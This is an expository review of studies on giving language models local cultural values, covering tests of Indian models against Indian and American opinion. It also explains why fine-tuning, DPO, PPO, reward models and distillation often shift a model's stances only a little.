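One test placed each model on a map of national values. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built the map from ten questions in the World Values Survey, such as how important God is in a person's life. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to self-expression. Each country is a point set by its people's average answers. Agarwal and colleagues asked each model every question 100 times and told it not to abstain.

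They compared each model's distance from Indian values with the distance between India and the United States. When they asked the questions in English without mentioning India, all six Indian models were further from Indian values than the United States was. AryaBhatta was close to India on tradition but closer to Western countries on self-expression, and Gajendra was the other way round. Sarvam-M was the closest of the six overall, but its base model, Mistral, was closer still.

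Prompting helped only a little. Telling the models to answer as an average person in India moved the global models about 20 percent closer to Indian values and the Indian models only 6 percent closer. Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indian models 18 percent closer, but mainly because they moved towards US values, which lie in the same direction.

### Measuring the tilt

The map uses only ten questions, so the team also took 94 from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes, choosing ones on which Indians and Americans give different answers. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them in each country:

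similarity = 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance.

The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap at all. The tilt is then

tilt = [similarity(model, India) − similarity(model, US)] ÷ [1 − similarity(India, US)].

The denominator is the distance between the two countries. A model's distances to the two countries can't differ by more than that, so the tilt always lies between −1 (fully American) and +1 (fully Indian).

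When asked, for example, whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30 percent of Indians said very good and 17 percent very bad, while 63 percent of Americans said very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 percent. Based on the rounded percentages, the similarity of Sarvam-M's answer is about 0.23 to India's and 0.59 to the United States', and the similarity between the two countries is 0.48. The tilt is (0.23 − 0.59) ÷ (1 − 0.48), or about −0.7.

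Across all 94 questions, Sarvam-M leaned an average of 22 percent of the way towards American opinion, more than Mistral did. Nanda and Krutrim-2 also leaned towards the United States. The other three Indian models were close to zero, and none of the six leaned significantly towards India when asked in English.

A tilt near zero can mean that a model balances Indian and American views, or that it barely responds to the question. On military rule, a model that chose at random among the five options, which include refusing to answer, would have a tilt of about +0.6 and look strongly Indian, because Indian opinion on this question is spread fairly evenly. A model that always favours the first option also ends up with an even spread, because the test averages each model's answers over different orderings of the options.

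The table compares four Indian models with the global models that Agarwal and colleagues treat as their bases. The knowledge scores are percentages of correct answers to multiple-choice questions from the CulturalBench test, 46 about Indian customs and 20 about American ones. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Base and Indian model | Knowledge of India | Knowledge of the US | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion |
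|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Gemma 7B → AryaBhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |

In all four pairs, the Indian model's answers were more similar to Indian opinion than the base model's were. But they were also more similar to American opinion, as would happen if the adapted models had just become less sure of their answers. Gajendra and Airavata are the most likely to have become less sure, because they did little better than chance on a separate test of etiquette. Reporting how widely each model spread its probabilities across the possible answers would help to test this explanation.

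### Less knowledge of India

Gajendra's score on the Indian questions fell from 57 to 45 percent, and Airavata's from 57 to 52. AryaBhatta's gain and Sarvam-M's loss mean little, since each is about one question out of 46. Agarwal and colleagues mark both as statistically significant, but that is possible only if they counted the 120 repetitions of each question as separate evidence.

The larger losses may include formatting failures, like those that distorted the etiquette-trained models' exam scores, as well as forgetting. The team compared the Indian models with chat versions of the base models, reasoning that chat training adds no factual knowledge. But chat training does teach a model to answer in the required form, and the team counted unusable answers as wrong.

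The largest drop was in applying customs to a situation. Agarwal and colleagues tested the models on 29 of NormAd's etiquette stories, all set in India. When the prompt named only the country, Mistral got 61 percent right and Sarvam-M got 35 percent, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing. When the prompt also stated the relevant rule, so that no knowledge of India was needed, Mistral got 78 percent and Sarvam-M 64 percent. So at least part of Sarvam-M's deficit must come from something other than lost knowledge of customs.

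### In ordinary writing

To test whether the differences matter in use, Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 people in India to write short pieces about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote unaided, and others got suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed.

Essays written with Sarvam-M had an average similarity of 0.575 to the unaided essays, only slightly higher than the 0.559 for essays written with GPT-4o. For foods and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions, such as pizza or Oprah Winfrey, were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

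Another group used Sarvam-M with an instruction saying that the writer was Indian. All of the model's first suggestions were then Indian, but it still described food and festivals in stock phrases such as "spices that tell a story", and the essays were no closer to unaided Indian writing than those written without the instruction. The model could evidently suggest Indian food and festivals, but did not do so by default. These results are about content and style, and don't show what values the model expresses.

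### What went into the Indian models

Agarwal and colleagues call all of this regional fine-tuning, but the models' training varied greatly. The table separates continued pretraining from fine-tuning and shows whether any of the data was meant to convey Indian values.

| Model | Starting model | Continued pretraining | Later training | Data meant to convey Indian values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Llama 3 | 65 billion tokens of Hindi | Instructions and safety examples in Hindi and English | None identified |
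| Airavata | OpenHathi, made from Llama 2 | Yes, when Sarvam AI made OpenHathi | 385,000 examples, mostly English or translated from it | None |
| Sarvam-M | Mistral Small | None described | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Some answers rewritten to suit India |
| Gajendra | Llama 2 or a model derived from it | None identified | Translated instructions | None identified |
| AryaBhatta | Gemma 7B | None identified | Fine-tuning on Indian-language data | None identified |
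| Krutrim-2 | Apparently none | Apparently pretrained from scratch | Instruction tuning | None identified |

The last three rows are the least certain because they rely mostly on Agarwal and colleagues' descriptions, not the developers' own. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) also classifies Gajendra as a fine-tuned model and lists it under the Llama 2 licence. OpenHathi has the same licence, so Gajendra could have started from either Llama 2 or OpenHathi.

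*Airavata* (Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning OpenHathi with LoRA, so Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of the resulting model with Llama 2 combines the effects of two training stages carried out by different teams. The fine-tuning probably did not cause the loss of knowledge, because it raised the model's score from 36 to 41 percent on English exam questions and from 32 to 35 percent on Hindi translations of them. The loss more likely came from the earlier stage or from the lack of Meta's chat training.

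Little of the fine-tuning data was originally Indian. Most of the Hindi examples were machine translations from English. People also submitted their own prompts, many in Indian languages, but Llama 2 70B wrote the answers. Only 6,055 examples, under 2 percent of the total, came from how-to articles in Hindi. The closest thing to value data was a set of 5,000 conversations that the American company Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless, along with their Hindi translations.

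**Sarvam-M.** Sarvam AI selected 3.7 million prompts for fine-tuning and produced about a third of the answers in ten Indian languages. It later used reinforcement learning on maths, programming and following instructions. In a step it calls character training, the company used a Llama model to find politically biased answers, about 0.5 percent of the total, and replaced them, partly with answers from R1 1776, Perplexity's uncensored version of DeepSeek-R1. It then rewrote about 5 percent of the answers to suit an Indian context.

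If that 5 percent applies to all 3.7 million prompts, the company rewrote about 185,000 answers, some 20 times the number of prompts in Bhatia and colleagues' value dataset. But it chose requests involving subjects such as daily life, customs, geography, education and work, including one for a career plan for a hotel worker who wanted to move into technology. An answer can suit India by naming Indian employers without taking a position on anything Indians and Americans disagree about. Sarvam-M is the only one of the six with a documented attempt at anything like value tuning, and that attempt was mostly about local relevance.

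### Capability and values came apart

Sarvam-M's results on general benchmarks make it hard to argue that a loss of capability kept it from taking on local values. By Sarvam AI's figures, its score on English exam questions fell from 88 to 87 percent, while school maths rose from 92 to 94 and instruction following from 82 to 87. On exam questions in Indian languages, it rose from 64 to 79. These figures make Sarvam-M look somewhat better than it is, because it was allowed to reason step by step before answering. Even so, the company still had room to accept some loss of capability, and the model still leaned towards American opinion.

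Gajendra did worse on both Indian and American knowledge, with no clear gain in Indian values. So a developer's changes can fail to make a model's values local whether the model loses a lot of capability or only a little. Four pairs of models are too few to establish how capability loss and value change are related in general, but they do rule out the idea that losing foreign capability makes a model's values local.

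Nanda is the most useful case for the three-step argument, which holds that deeper value change requires more local text. Its developers trained it on 65 billion tokens of Hindi, many times the amount in the Basque experiments, using a method that updates only part of the network. In English, its answers were still closer to American opinion (a similarity of 0.61) than to Indian opinion (0.54). When both the questions and the instructions were in Hindi, the two similarities were nearly equal, at 0.58 for American opinion and 0.59 for Indian.

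Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Nanda's base model, scored 0.53 and 0.64 in Hindi. The difference between these scores and Nanda's is the best sign in the study that large amounts of local text can change the opinions a model expresses, at least in the local language. But Nanda's scores were only neutral, which could also result from a more even spread of answers. Without results for Nanda's actual base model, it is also impossible to say how much of the difference came from the Hindi training.

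Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the cause is the imbalance between the large amount of Western text in pretraining and the small amount of mostly translated data added afterwards. They did not vary either amount, so this remains a hypothesis. Krutrim-2 complicates this explanation, since a model pretrained in India would have no foreign base model to inherit values from, yet Krutrim-2's similarity was 0.35 to Indian opinion and 0.46 to American opinion. It may have learned from much the same Western text.

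The study shows that teaching a model Indian languages is not enough to give it Indian values. It does not show that value tuning fails, because none of the six models is known to have trained on data about what Indians believe. The next section covers why tuning on such data often changes little.

### Models from Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Other countries have built models with the same hope. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected the Re3Culture dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in two standard questionnaires about values, answered questions about concrete situations, and ranked the values behind each answer.

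The researchers compared these people's values with those expressed by five regional models: Swallow and LLM-jp from Japan, EXAONE and A.X from South Korea, and SEA-LION from Singapore. They also tested leading general models and 22 versions of Qwen3.5 27B, each tuned with LoRA for one country on one of six datasets. Two of the datasets came directly from surveys. One used the World Values Survey and had only 222 to 258 examples per country. The other also used Pew surveys and had 271 to 891.

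Yao and colleagues used random subsets of each country's participants as a benchmark, some containing only a fifth of them. Asking the models to answer as members of the culture improved the match for general, regional and tuned models, but a substantial gap remained between them and the random subsets. The models' answers also varied less than real people's, and generally resembled those of adults under 45 more than those of older adults.

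The survey-tuned models matter most here because they were trained on evidence of what people in each country believe. They still did not close the gap, which suggests that a few hundred survey answers are not enough, but the way the researchers prepared the data may also have contributed. They reduced each country's responses to the most common answer, and a model that always gives that answer will misstate the average whenever a large minority disagrees.

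Yao and colleagues did not compare the regional models with their base models, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of localization. SEA-LION, for example, is built on Qwen. It might be much closer to Singaporean values than the original Qwen model and still match them less closely than a random group of Singaporeans does.

### How far can a survey be trusted?

A model can match a country on a survey by accident. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ten American and Chinese models a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede and asked each model to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers stayed close to the middle of the scales for every country. India was the closest match, but only because Indians' own scores are near the global average.

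To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues calculated

deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average ÷ model's distance from the country.

At a ratio of 1, the model is no closer to the country than the global average is. India's ratio was 1.02, so despite their apparent success there, the models were barely closer to India than the global average is. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States and 0.87 for China. Chinese and American models both matched the United States better than they matched China.

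In one survey, therefore, the models match India best, while on the map every Indian model is further from India than the United States is. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different questions, models and instructions. But they show how much conclusions about a model's values can depend on the survey.

National averages also hide disagreement within a country. On one of the questionnaires in Re3Culture, the average distance between demographic groups in the same country was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between countries. A model whose answers are closer to American opinion on average might still match the views of many Indians, perhaps more often those of the young than the old.

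The most serious doubt is whether answers to general questions predict judgments in particular cases. Yao and colleagues used each participant's questionnaire to rank Schwartz's ten broad values. They then looked at pairs of values where the person had ranked one above the other when answering a concrete question. The questionnaire correctly predicted which value ranked higher about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

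One reason is that people's priorities change with the subject, so no single ranking of values can predict them across subjects. On law and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity (0.361 against 0.115).

The 53 percent figure probably understates the connection, because a language model sorted the values people had named into the ten categories, and any mistakes would push the result towards chance. The test also concerned individuals, while Agarwal and colleagues compared models with whole populations, whose averages may be steadier. But a separate result also suggests that the connection is weak. Asking general models to play a member of the culture improved their match on Hofstede's questionnaire without consistently improving it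 on concrete questions.

Checking only a model's final answers would not solve the problem, because people can reach the same answer for different reasons. Two Singaporeans agreed that neighbours should not pressure anyone to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. One cared most about educating people with facts, and the other about people's freedom to choose how they live. A model could copy their shared answer and still go wrong on a question where those priorities lead to different conclusions.

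Ordinary preference data is not an easy substitute either. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for preferring some AI answers over others in 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 percent of the feedback mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. A developer who treats these preferences as evidence of local values will therefore mostly train the model to be helpful.

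Agarwal and colleagues' results therefore describe how the Indian models answer survey questions, but they are weak evidence of how Sarvam-M would advise a family about caring for an elderly parent. The same caution applies to a value-tuned model that does well on a survey. Re3Culture has no Indian participants, so someone would first have to collect the same kind of judgments in India to test the Indian models on concrete situations.

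## Why does value tuning often change so little?

The Indian models' foreign values are unsurprising, since none of the six is known to have been trained on what Indians believe. The shortfall in Yao and colleagues' models is harder to explain, because those models were tuned on surveys of what people believe. Experiments on value tuning suggest several causes, each with a different remedy.

### Fine-tuning settles many stances early

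Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning usually shapes a model's values more than preference optimization does, even when nobody intends it to. One might expect the opposite, since preference optimization trains on judgments of which answer is better. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one of two general-purpose datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca supplied 47,000 examples of everyday tasks that an older OpenAI model had written. The team saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy the same value questions.

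Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9 percent of training. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15.

The stances in the data explain the difference. Of the examples that touched on the eleven test topics, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral, while 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent were refusals in the style of GPT-3.5 rather than even-handed discussion. The pretrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered a question about stopping immigration with a plain no, but after training on WildChat it began its answer by saying that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

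Google DeepMind found something similar in much larger models. Its researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, then compared them with the released versions on tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The results were very similar, which surprised the team. The comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining, because both versions had undergone pretraining and fine-tuning. The tests also covered safety behaviour, not opinions, and the researchers warn against extending the result to other model families.

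Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO in *Do LLMs Have Values?* They trained two chat models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, to change how strongly the models expressed each of Schwartz's ten values. Supervised fine-tuning produced a larger shift in 19 of the 20 cases. On their scale, the average shift for Llama was 0.63 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.43 with DPO. For Qwen, it was 0.49 and 0.27.

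Loss of capability doesn't explain why later stages add so little. Bhatia and colleagues' models changed their stances substantially during fine-tuning without scoring lower on standard benchmarks. Those stances depended on the training examples, with WildChat and Alpaca producing different ones. A developer who fine-tunes on translated English instructions, as Airavata's did, therefore influences the model's values before any value tuning begins.

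### When the preferred and rejected answers agree

A preference pair can only teach a model the differences between its two answers. If both answers to a question about abortion are neutral and the judge prefers the clearer one, the model learns to be clearer, but the pair doesn't train it to change its stance on abortion.

Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance between the two answers in a preference pair the value gap. They measured it in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used preference datasets, by estimating how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on its topic and calculating the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For most pairs the distance was very small, and the answers often differed only in style or tone.

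To test whether this kept the stances from changing, the team trained the fine-tuned models on such ordinary data and on their 9,453 pairs built to disagree. The table shows how far support for each position moved in the 3-billion-weight Llama model after training on WildChat. A change of 1 would mean going from no support to complete support.

| Topic | Preference data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
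| Abortion | UltraFeedback | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Built to favour support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Immigration | UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Built to favour support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Climate action | UltraFeedback | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action | Built to favour support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |

The DPO results are strong evidence for the explanation. With ordinary data, support hardly moved on any of the three topics, but with the built data it rose by 0.44 to 0.84. The starting model and the algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from the data.

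The other two algorithms fit it less well. PPO moved the model further with ordinary data than with the built data on all three topics, and SimPO did so on immigration and climate action but not abortion. One reason may be that the runs on ordinary data were longer. Each run made three passes over its dataset, and UltraFeedback has 60,908 pairs, more than six times as many as the built set. Many small updates in roughly the same direction can add up. The paper's summary that ordinary preference data causes "minimal to no value drift" also seems too strong, since support for climate action rose by 0.27.

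The model's stances changed little in the long DPO run on UltraFeedback but sharply in the much shorter one, so there is no sign that it lacked capacity for new values. It needed training pairs whose two answers take different stances on the value in question. Developers can check for such pairs before training by classifying the stance of both answers in a sample. General feedback probably contains few of them, since the people in Re3Culture seldom gave agreement with their values as a reason for preferring an answer.

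### Anchoring to the starting model

Even with a wide value gap, PPO barely changed the Llama model's stances. When Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels so that the opposing answers became the preferred ones, opposition to immigration rose by 0.08 with PPO and 0.46 with DPO. They attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty for drifting from the reference model. The model's stances moved further when they lowered β, the strength of that penalty.

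The formula for the ideal result of such training shows why an uncommon stance is especially hard to establish. Training multiplies the odds of a favoured answer by a factor that depends on the reward and on β, and the starting odds still count. In the earlier example, a factor of 16 took support for immigration from 20 to 80 percent. If the model had started at 1 percent, the same factor would have taken it only to about 14 percent:

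(1 ÷ 99) × 16 ≈ 0.16, or odds of about 1 to 6.

To get from 1 to 80 percent, the model would have to move by at least 3.2 nats on that question, nearly four times the 0.83 nats needed from 20 percent. The shift is even harder with PPO because it trains on answers the model writes itself. If the model almost never argues against immigration, there is rarely such an answer to reward.

DPO has no separate penalty, but its loss compares the trained model with the same kind of reference. Bhatia and colleagues describe an amplifying effect, in which DPO strongly reinforces a stance that the fine-tuned model already tends to take but moves it only partway towards one that it doesn't. They attribute this to a training signal that is strongest when the preferred answer is already likely, but the loss formula doesn't support that explanation. When training starts, the trained model and the reference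 are identical, so every pair of answers gets the same weight, however likely the answers are. The multiplication of odds is a simpler explanation.

Their detailed results support the amplifier in one model but not in the other. When DPO favoured support, it raised that stance in the 4-billion-weight Qwen model by an average of 0.44 over the eleven topics. When it favoured opposition, the average rise was 0.23. For the Llama model, the averages were 0.42 for support and 0.49 for opposition. Llama's opposition rose by more than 0.5 on five topics, including 0.90 on abortion, so it must have become the most common stance on each of them. Support may have had less room to grow, but "partway" does not describe these results well.

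The paper's main text gives 0.46 as the change in *support* for immigration after DPO training on the opposing answers, but the full results in the appendix show that opposition rose by 0.46, while support fell by 0.06 and neutrality by 0.40. Anyone who relied on the main text would wrongly conclude that training a model to oppose immigration had made it much more favourable.

The statement about β in DPO also looks reversed. According to the paper, a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference and reduces the change in its values. In the standard DPO loss, the model's confidence in a pair depends on β × Δ, where Δ is how far the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one, in nats, relative to the reference. For 95 percent confidence, β × Δ has to reach about 2.9. That takes a gain of 29 nats when β is 0.1, the paper's setting, but only 6 nats when β is 0.5. A smaller β should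 therefore let the model move further, as the paper says it does in PPO. However, a small β also shrinks the gradient, so a short run could in principle show the effect the paper describes, and its chart of the experiment doesn't give the figures needed to check. A developer who wants a larger change in values should test a smaller β first.

**How much is due to anchoring?** The comparison between algorithms has a serious weakness. Following common practice for each algorithm, the team used a learning rate for DPO that was 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO (0.00001 versus 0.0000005). SimPO usually moved the stances less than DPO did, and on the opposing answers it raised opposition to immigration by only 0.02. Anchoring can't explain this, because SimPO has no reference model, but the low learning rate might.

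The experiment that varied β is better evidence because it changed only the strength of PPO's penalty. PPO may also limit change less than the main text suggests. In another set of results in the appendix, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54. However, the appendix gives the same figures for two different models, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

Developers keep a model near its starting point partly to protect its existing capabilities, so a weaker penalty or a higher learning rate might change more stances but also reduce those capabilities. This trade-off comes from the settings of one training stage and would exist even if the model had never learned a local language. Developers might avoid it by first using supervised examples to raise the uncommon stance from 1 percent to, say, 20 percent. Preference optimization could then complete the shift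 with a much smaller change to the model.

### A second round of fine-tuning, or DPO?

The order of training stages matters too, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, showed by giving models a known preference and then trying to remove it. They used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often give different answers. There were 200 such questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. The team reworded the training questions in 25 ways each and varied the share of examples with one group's answer from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10. Their measure was

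agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ answers matching either group.

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally often.

For the main test of removal, they fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. The copies' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained every copy again with each method on each of the eleven mixtures.

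A second round of supervised fine-tuning could bring any of the copies back to 0.5, and the mixture needed was between 40 and 60 percent. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and bringing a strongly partisan copy back to the middle took a clear majority of examples from the other side. Some copies trained with GRPO did not return to 0.5 with any mixture. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's signal can be weak when nearly all of a model's sampled answers are the same, because those answers earn the same reward and leave little difference to learn from.

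The loss functions account for the contrast between the other two methods. Suppose that a share p of the examples for a question favour the Democratic answer and the rest favour the Republican one. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model gives the Democratic answer with probability p, whatever it did before. A balanced dataset therefore pulls every model towards 50 percent. In DPO, the loss is lowest when

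new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ β,

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the Democratic answer's probability divided by the Republican answer's. If p is one half, the added term is zero, and the best the model can do is stay exactly where it is. With β at 0.1, a model that favours Republicans by 99 to 1 would need about 61 percent Democratic examples to reach the middle. Real training runs stop short of this ideal, but the formula predicts the pattern that Liu and colleagues observed.

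A national team that writes a balanced preference dataset and trains on it with DPO could therefore find that the training changed nothing. To fix this, the team can use supervised fine-tuning for the balanced data or overweight the missing side. Both need care, because training can also overshoot. On questions the data covered, the models' agreement scores were usually more lopsided than the data, and supervised fine-tuning and training paths ending in DPO exaggerated the majority view most. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their scores matched the data's mix of views more closely.

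Liu and colleagues ran eight general benchmarks and found that performance did not change systematically with the mixture of opinions the model was trained on, although the training itself could raise or lower it. Any loss in general skill came from the extra round of training, not from the values the model learned.

A model may pass a value test on release and then change when somebody trains it further. Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning finished models on the opposing group's answers and counting how many of their answers switched sides. Among models originally trained in two stages, those that had leaned Republican throughout switched 20 percent of their answers, while those that had started Republican and ended Democratic switched 37 percent. For models trained in three stages, the figures were 25 and 83 percent. A preference that training had reversed was easier to undo than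 one that every stage had reinforced, even when the models' scores looked equally partisan before the test.

This experiment has an important limit as evidence about foreign models. The team had used a short round of fine-tuning to instill the preferences it later removed. It could not measure any preferences the base models had before that, because those models chose the first option at least 95 percent of the time. A preference formed over trillions of tokens of pretraining might be harder to reset.

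### Questions and languages the data left out

A value dataset can include only a small fraction of the questions people will ask. Liu and colleagues kept some survey questions out of training to test how the models would answer them. Their answers moved in the same direction as the data, so the models had learned something more general than a list of answers. But the shift was smaller than on the questions used in training, and once one side supplied more than about 70 percent of the examples, making the data more one-sided had little further effect on the questions left out.

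The models also gave more answers that matched neither group when the training data didn't cover the question. This happened 8 to 19 percent of the time on those questions, compared with an average of no more than 2.5 percent on covered questions, with one exception at 8.5 percent. The natural remedy is to cover more questions rather than repeating the same ones. This weakness on uncovered questions may help explain why a few hundred survey answers did little for the models in Re3Culture, whose test included everyday situations that no survey had covered.

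A new language could be another gap in coverage, since most value data is in English. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested whether opinions learned in English also appear in other languages. They asked models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, which match voters with parties. Of 15 chat models, they kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed. Those six expressed much the same, mostly left-leaning opinions in every language. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which they favoured more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

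That similarity could have been a coincidence of how the models were trained. So the team tuned the political leanings of two of them, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, in English alone. They collected 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos and presented each with the answer options in both orders, which made 20,000 examples. They then used DPO to train one version of each model to give left-wing answers and another to give right-wing answers.

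Both models' opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. Weeber and colleagues describe only one significant difference between languages after this training, which was in Llama's view of the welfare state after it was trained on right-wing answers. Right-wing training also changed the models more than left-wing training did, because they started on the left and had further to move. Here too, DPO's effect was not largest where the model already agreed with the answers it was trained on.

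The change was weaker in free writing. When the team asked the models for opinionated summaries of political subjects, nearly all the versions still leaned left, even those with right-wing training, which leaned left the least. The training had consisted of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, so it also didn't cover essays. A developer who tests only with survey questions may overestimate how much a model has changed.

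In these languages, a model's stances can change without new local text. This counts against the second step of the three-step argument, that deeper value change needs more localization, but only for major European languages that the models already handled well. Weeber and colleagues expect that a language with little training text would also behave much like English, but they did not test one, so the result may not hold for Hindi or Basque. They add that languages such as Arabic or Chinese might give different results, because the cultures and political systems differ more. They also did not test whether the political training had damaged the models' other abilities.

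The same result is a problem for anyone who wants a model to hold different values in different languages. Training meant for Spain would also change what the model says to users in Germany. Separate models, or training examples that show different stances in different languages, might avoid this, but the study tested neither.

### Values inherited from the base model

Some values come from pretraining, and later training weakens them slowly. Christian and colleagues found this in reward models, which PPO relies on and developers normally build from an existing language model. They had ten leading reward models, based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

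They then compared the scores for two groups of words compiled by psychologists, one about agency (individual achievement and freedom) and the other about communion (relationships and care). They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which fits the same difference in values. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom".

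The same contrast was already present in the language models before they were turned into reward models, in both the chat and the purely pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Among chat models with 1 to 70 billion weights, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with size.

To measure how long the gap lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two small chat models, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped. They then used a different dataset to compare runs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the gap, but it took about 100,000 pairs or more to largely overcome it.

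Changing a model's values can take more than 100,000 pairs, or far fewer. Reward models that the team built from Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though their developers had used a training method that deliberately preserves much of the base model. By contrast, Bhatia and colleagues moved a model's stance on abortion by 0.84 with fewer than 10,000 pairs. Their pairs disagreed about abortion, whereas Christian and colleagues used general preference data in which few pairs would have contrasted freedom with love. The 100,000 figure is better understood as the number of pairs needed to wear down a difference that the data barely addresses.

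Lost capability probably doesn't explain this inheritance. The ten reward models were among the best on RewardBench, the standard test of how well such models pick the better answer, yet their values still differed. Christian and colleagues recommend that developers choose a base model for its values as well as its capability. Preference data that directly addresses the inherited value should also change it faster than more general data would, but they did not test this.

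The base model's values can limit the effect of PPO in two ways at once. The reference model keeps the trained model near those values, and a reward model built from the same base may score answers by them too. A national project could collect good local judgments and still have a reward model that only partly reflects them.

Some values seem to be more deeply rooted in a model than others. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted Qwen2.5 7B's expression of power by 0.84 on their scale but its expression of tradition by only 0.23, and DPO shifted tradition by only 0.09. From the results of a few methods, and without testing pretraining, they class tradition in that model as a value that only new pretraining is likely to change. Fine-tuning shifted tradition by 0.55 in Llama 3.2 3B, so tradition is not this resistant in every model. Zhang and colleagues report that their approach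 to changing values did not reduce general capability.

**Values inherited through distillation.** A model can also inherit values from a model other than its base. Developers often train a weaker model on answers written by a stronger one, which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models towards opposite groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then had each model answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests: school maths, academic exams, and puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. None of the tests asked for political or religious opinions. The researchers then trained smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on those answers.

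In every reported combination, the smaller model trained on one teacher's answers agreed more with that teacher's group than the smaller model trained on the other teacher's answers did. This was true even when the smaller models were trained only on worked maths problems. It also held for survey questions that the teachers had never trained on.

This could matter for Indian models such as Airavata, which was trained partly on answers from Llama 2 70B. Even if those answers took no position on anything Indians and Americans disagree about, they might have passed on some of Llama's values. An ordinary teacher may have less influence than the teachers Liu and colleagues chose, which had clearly opposed preferences. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same Hindi prompts, one with answers written by Llama and the other with answers written by Indians, and compare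 their stances on questions that neither set of answers covers.

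## When does capability loss from localization really limit value change?

Value tuning can change a model's stance on abortion with fewer than 10,000 pairs of answers, far less training than a new language takes. Limits on language training therefore don't usually limit value change. But capability loss from language training can limit it when that training comes after chat training, when the model barely knows the local language, or when examples alone can't teach the values and the developer has to train on documents too.

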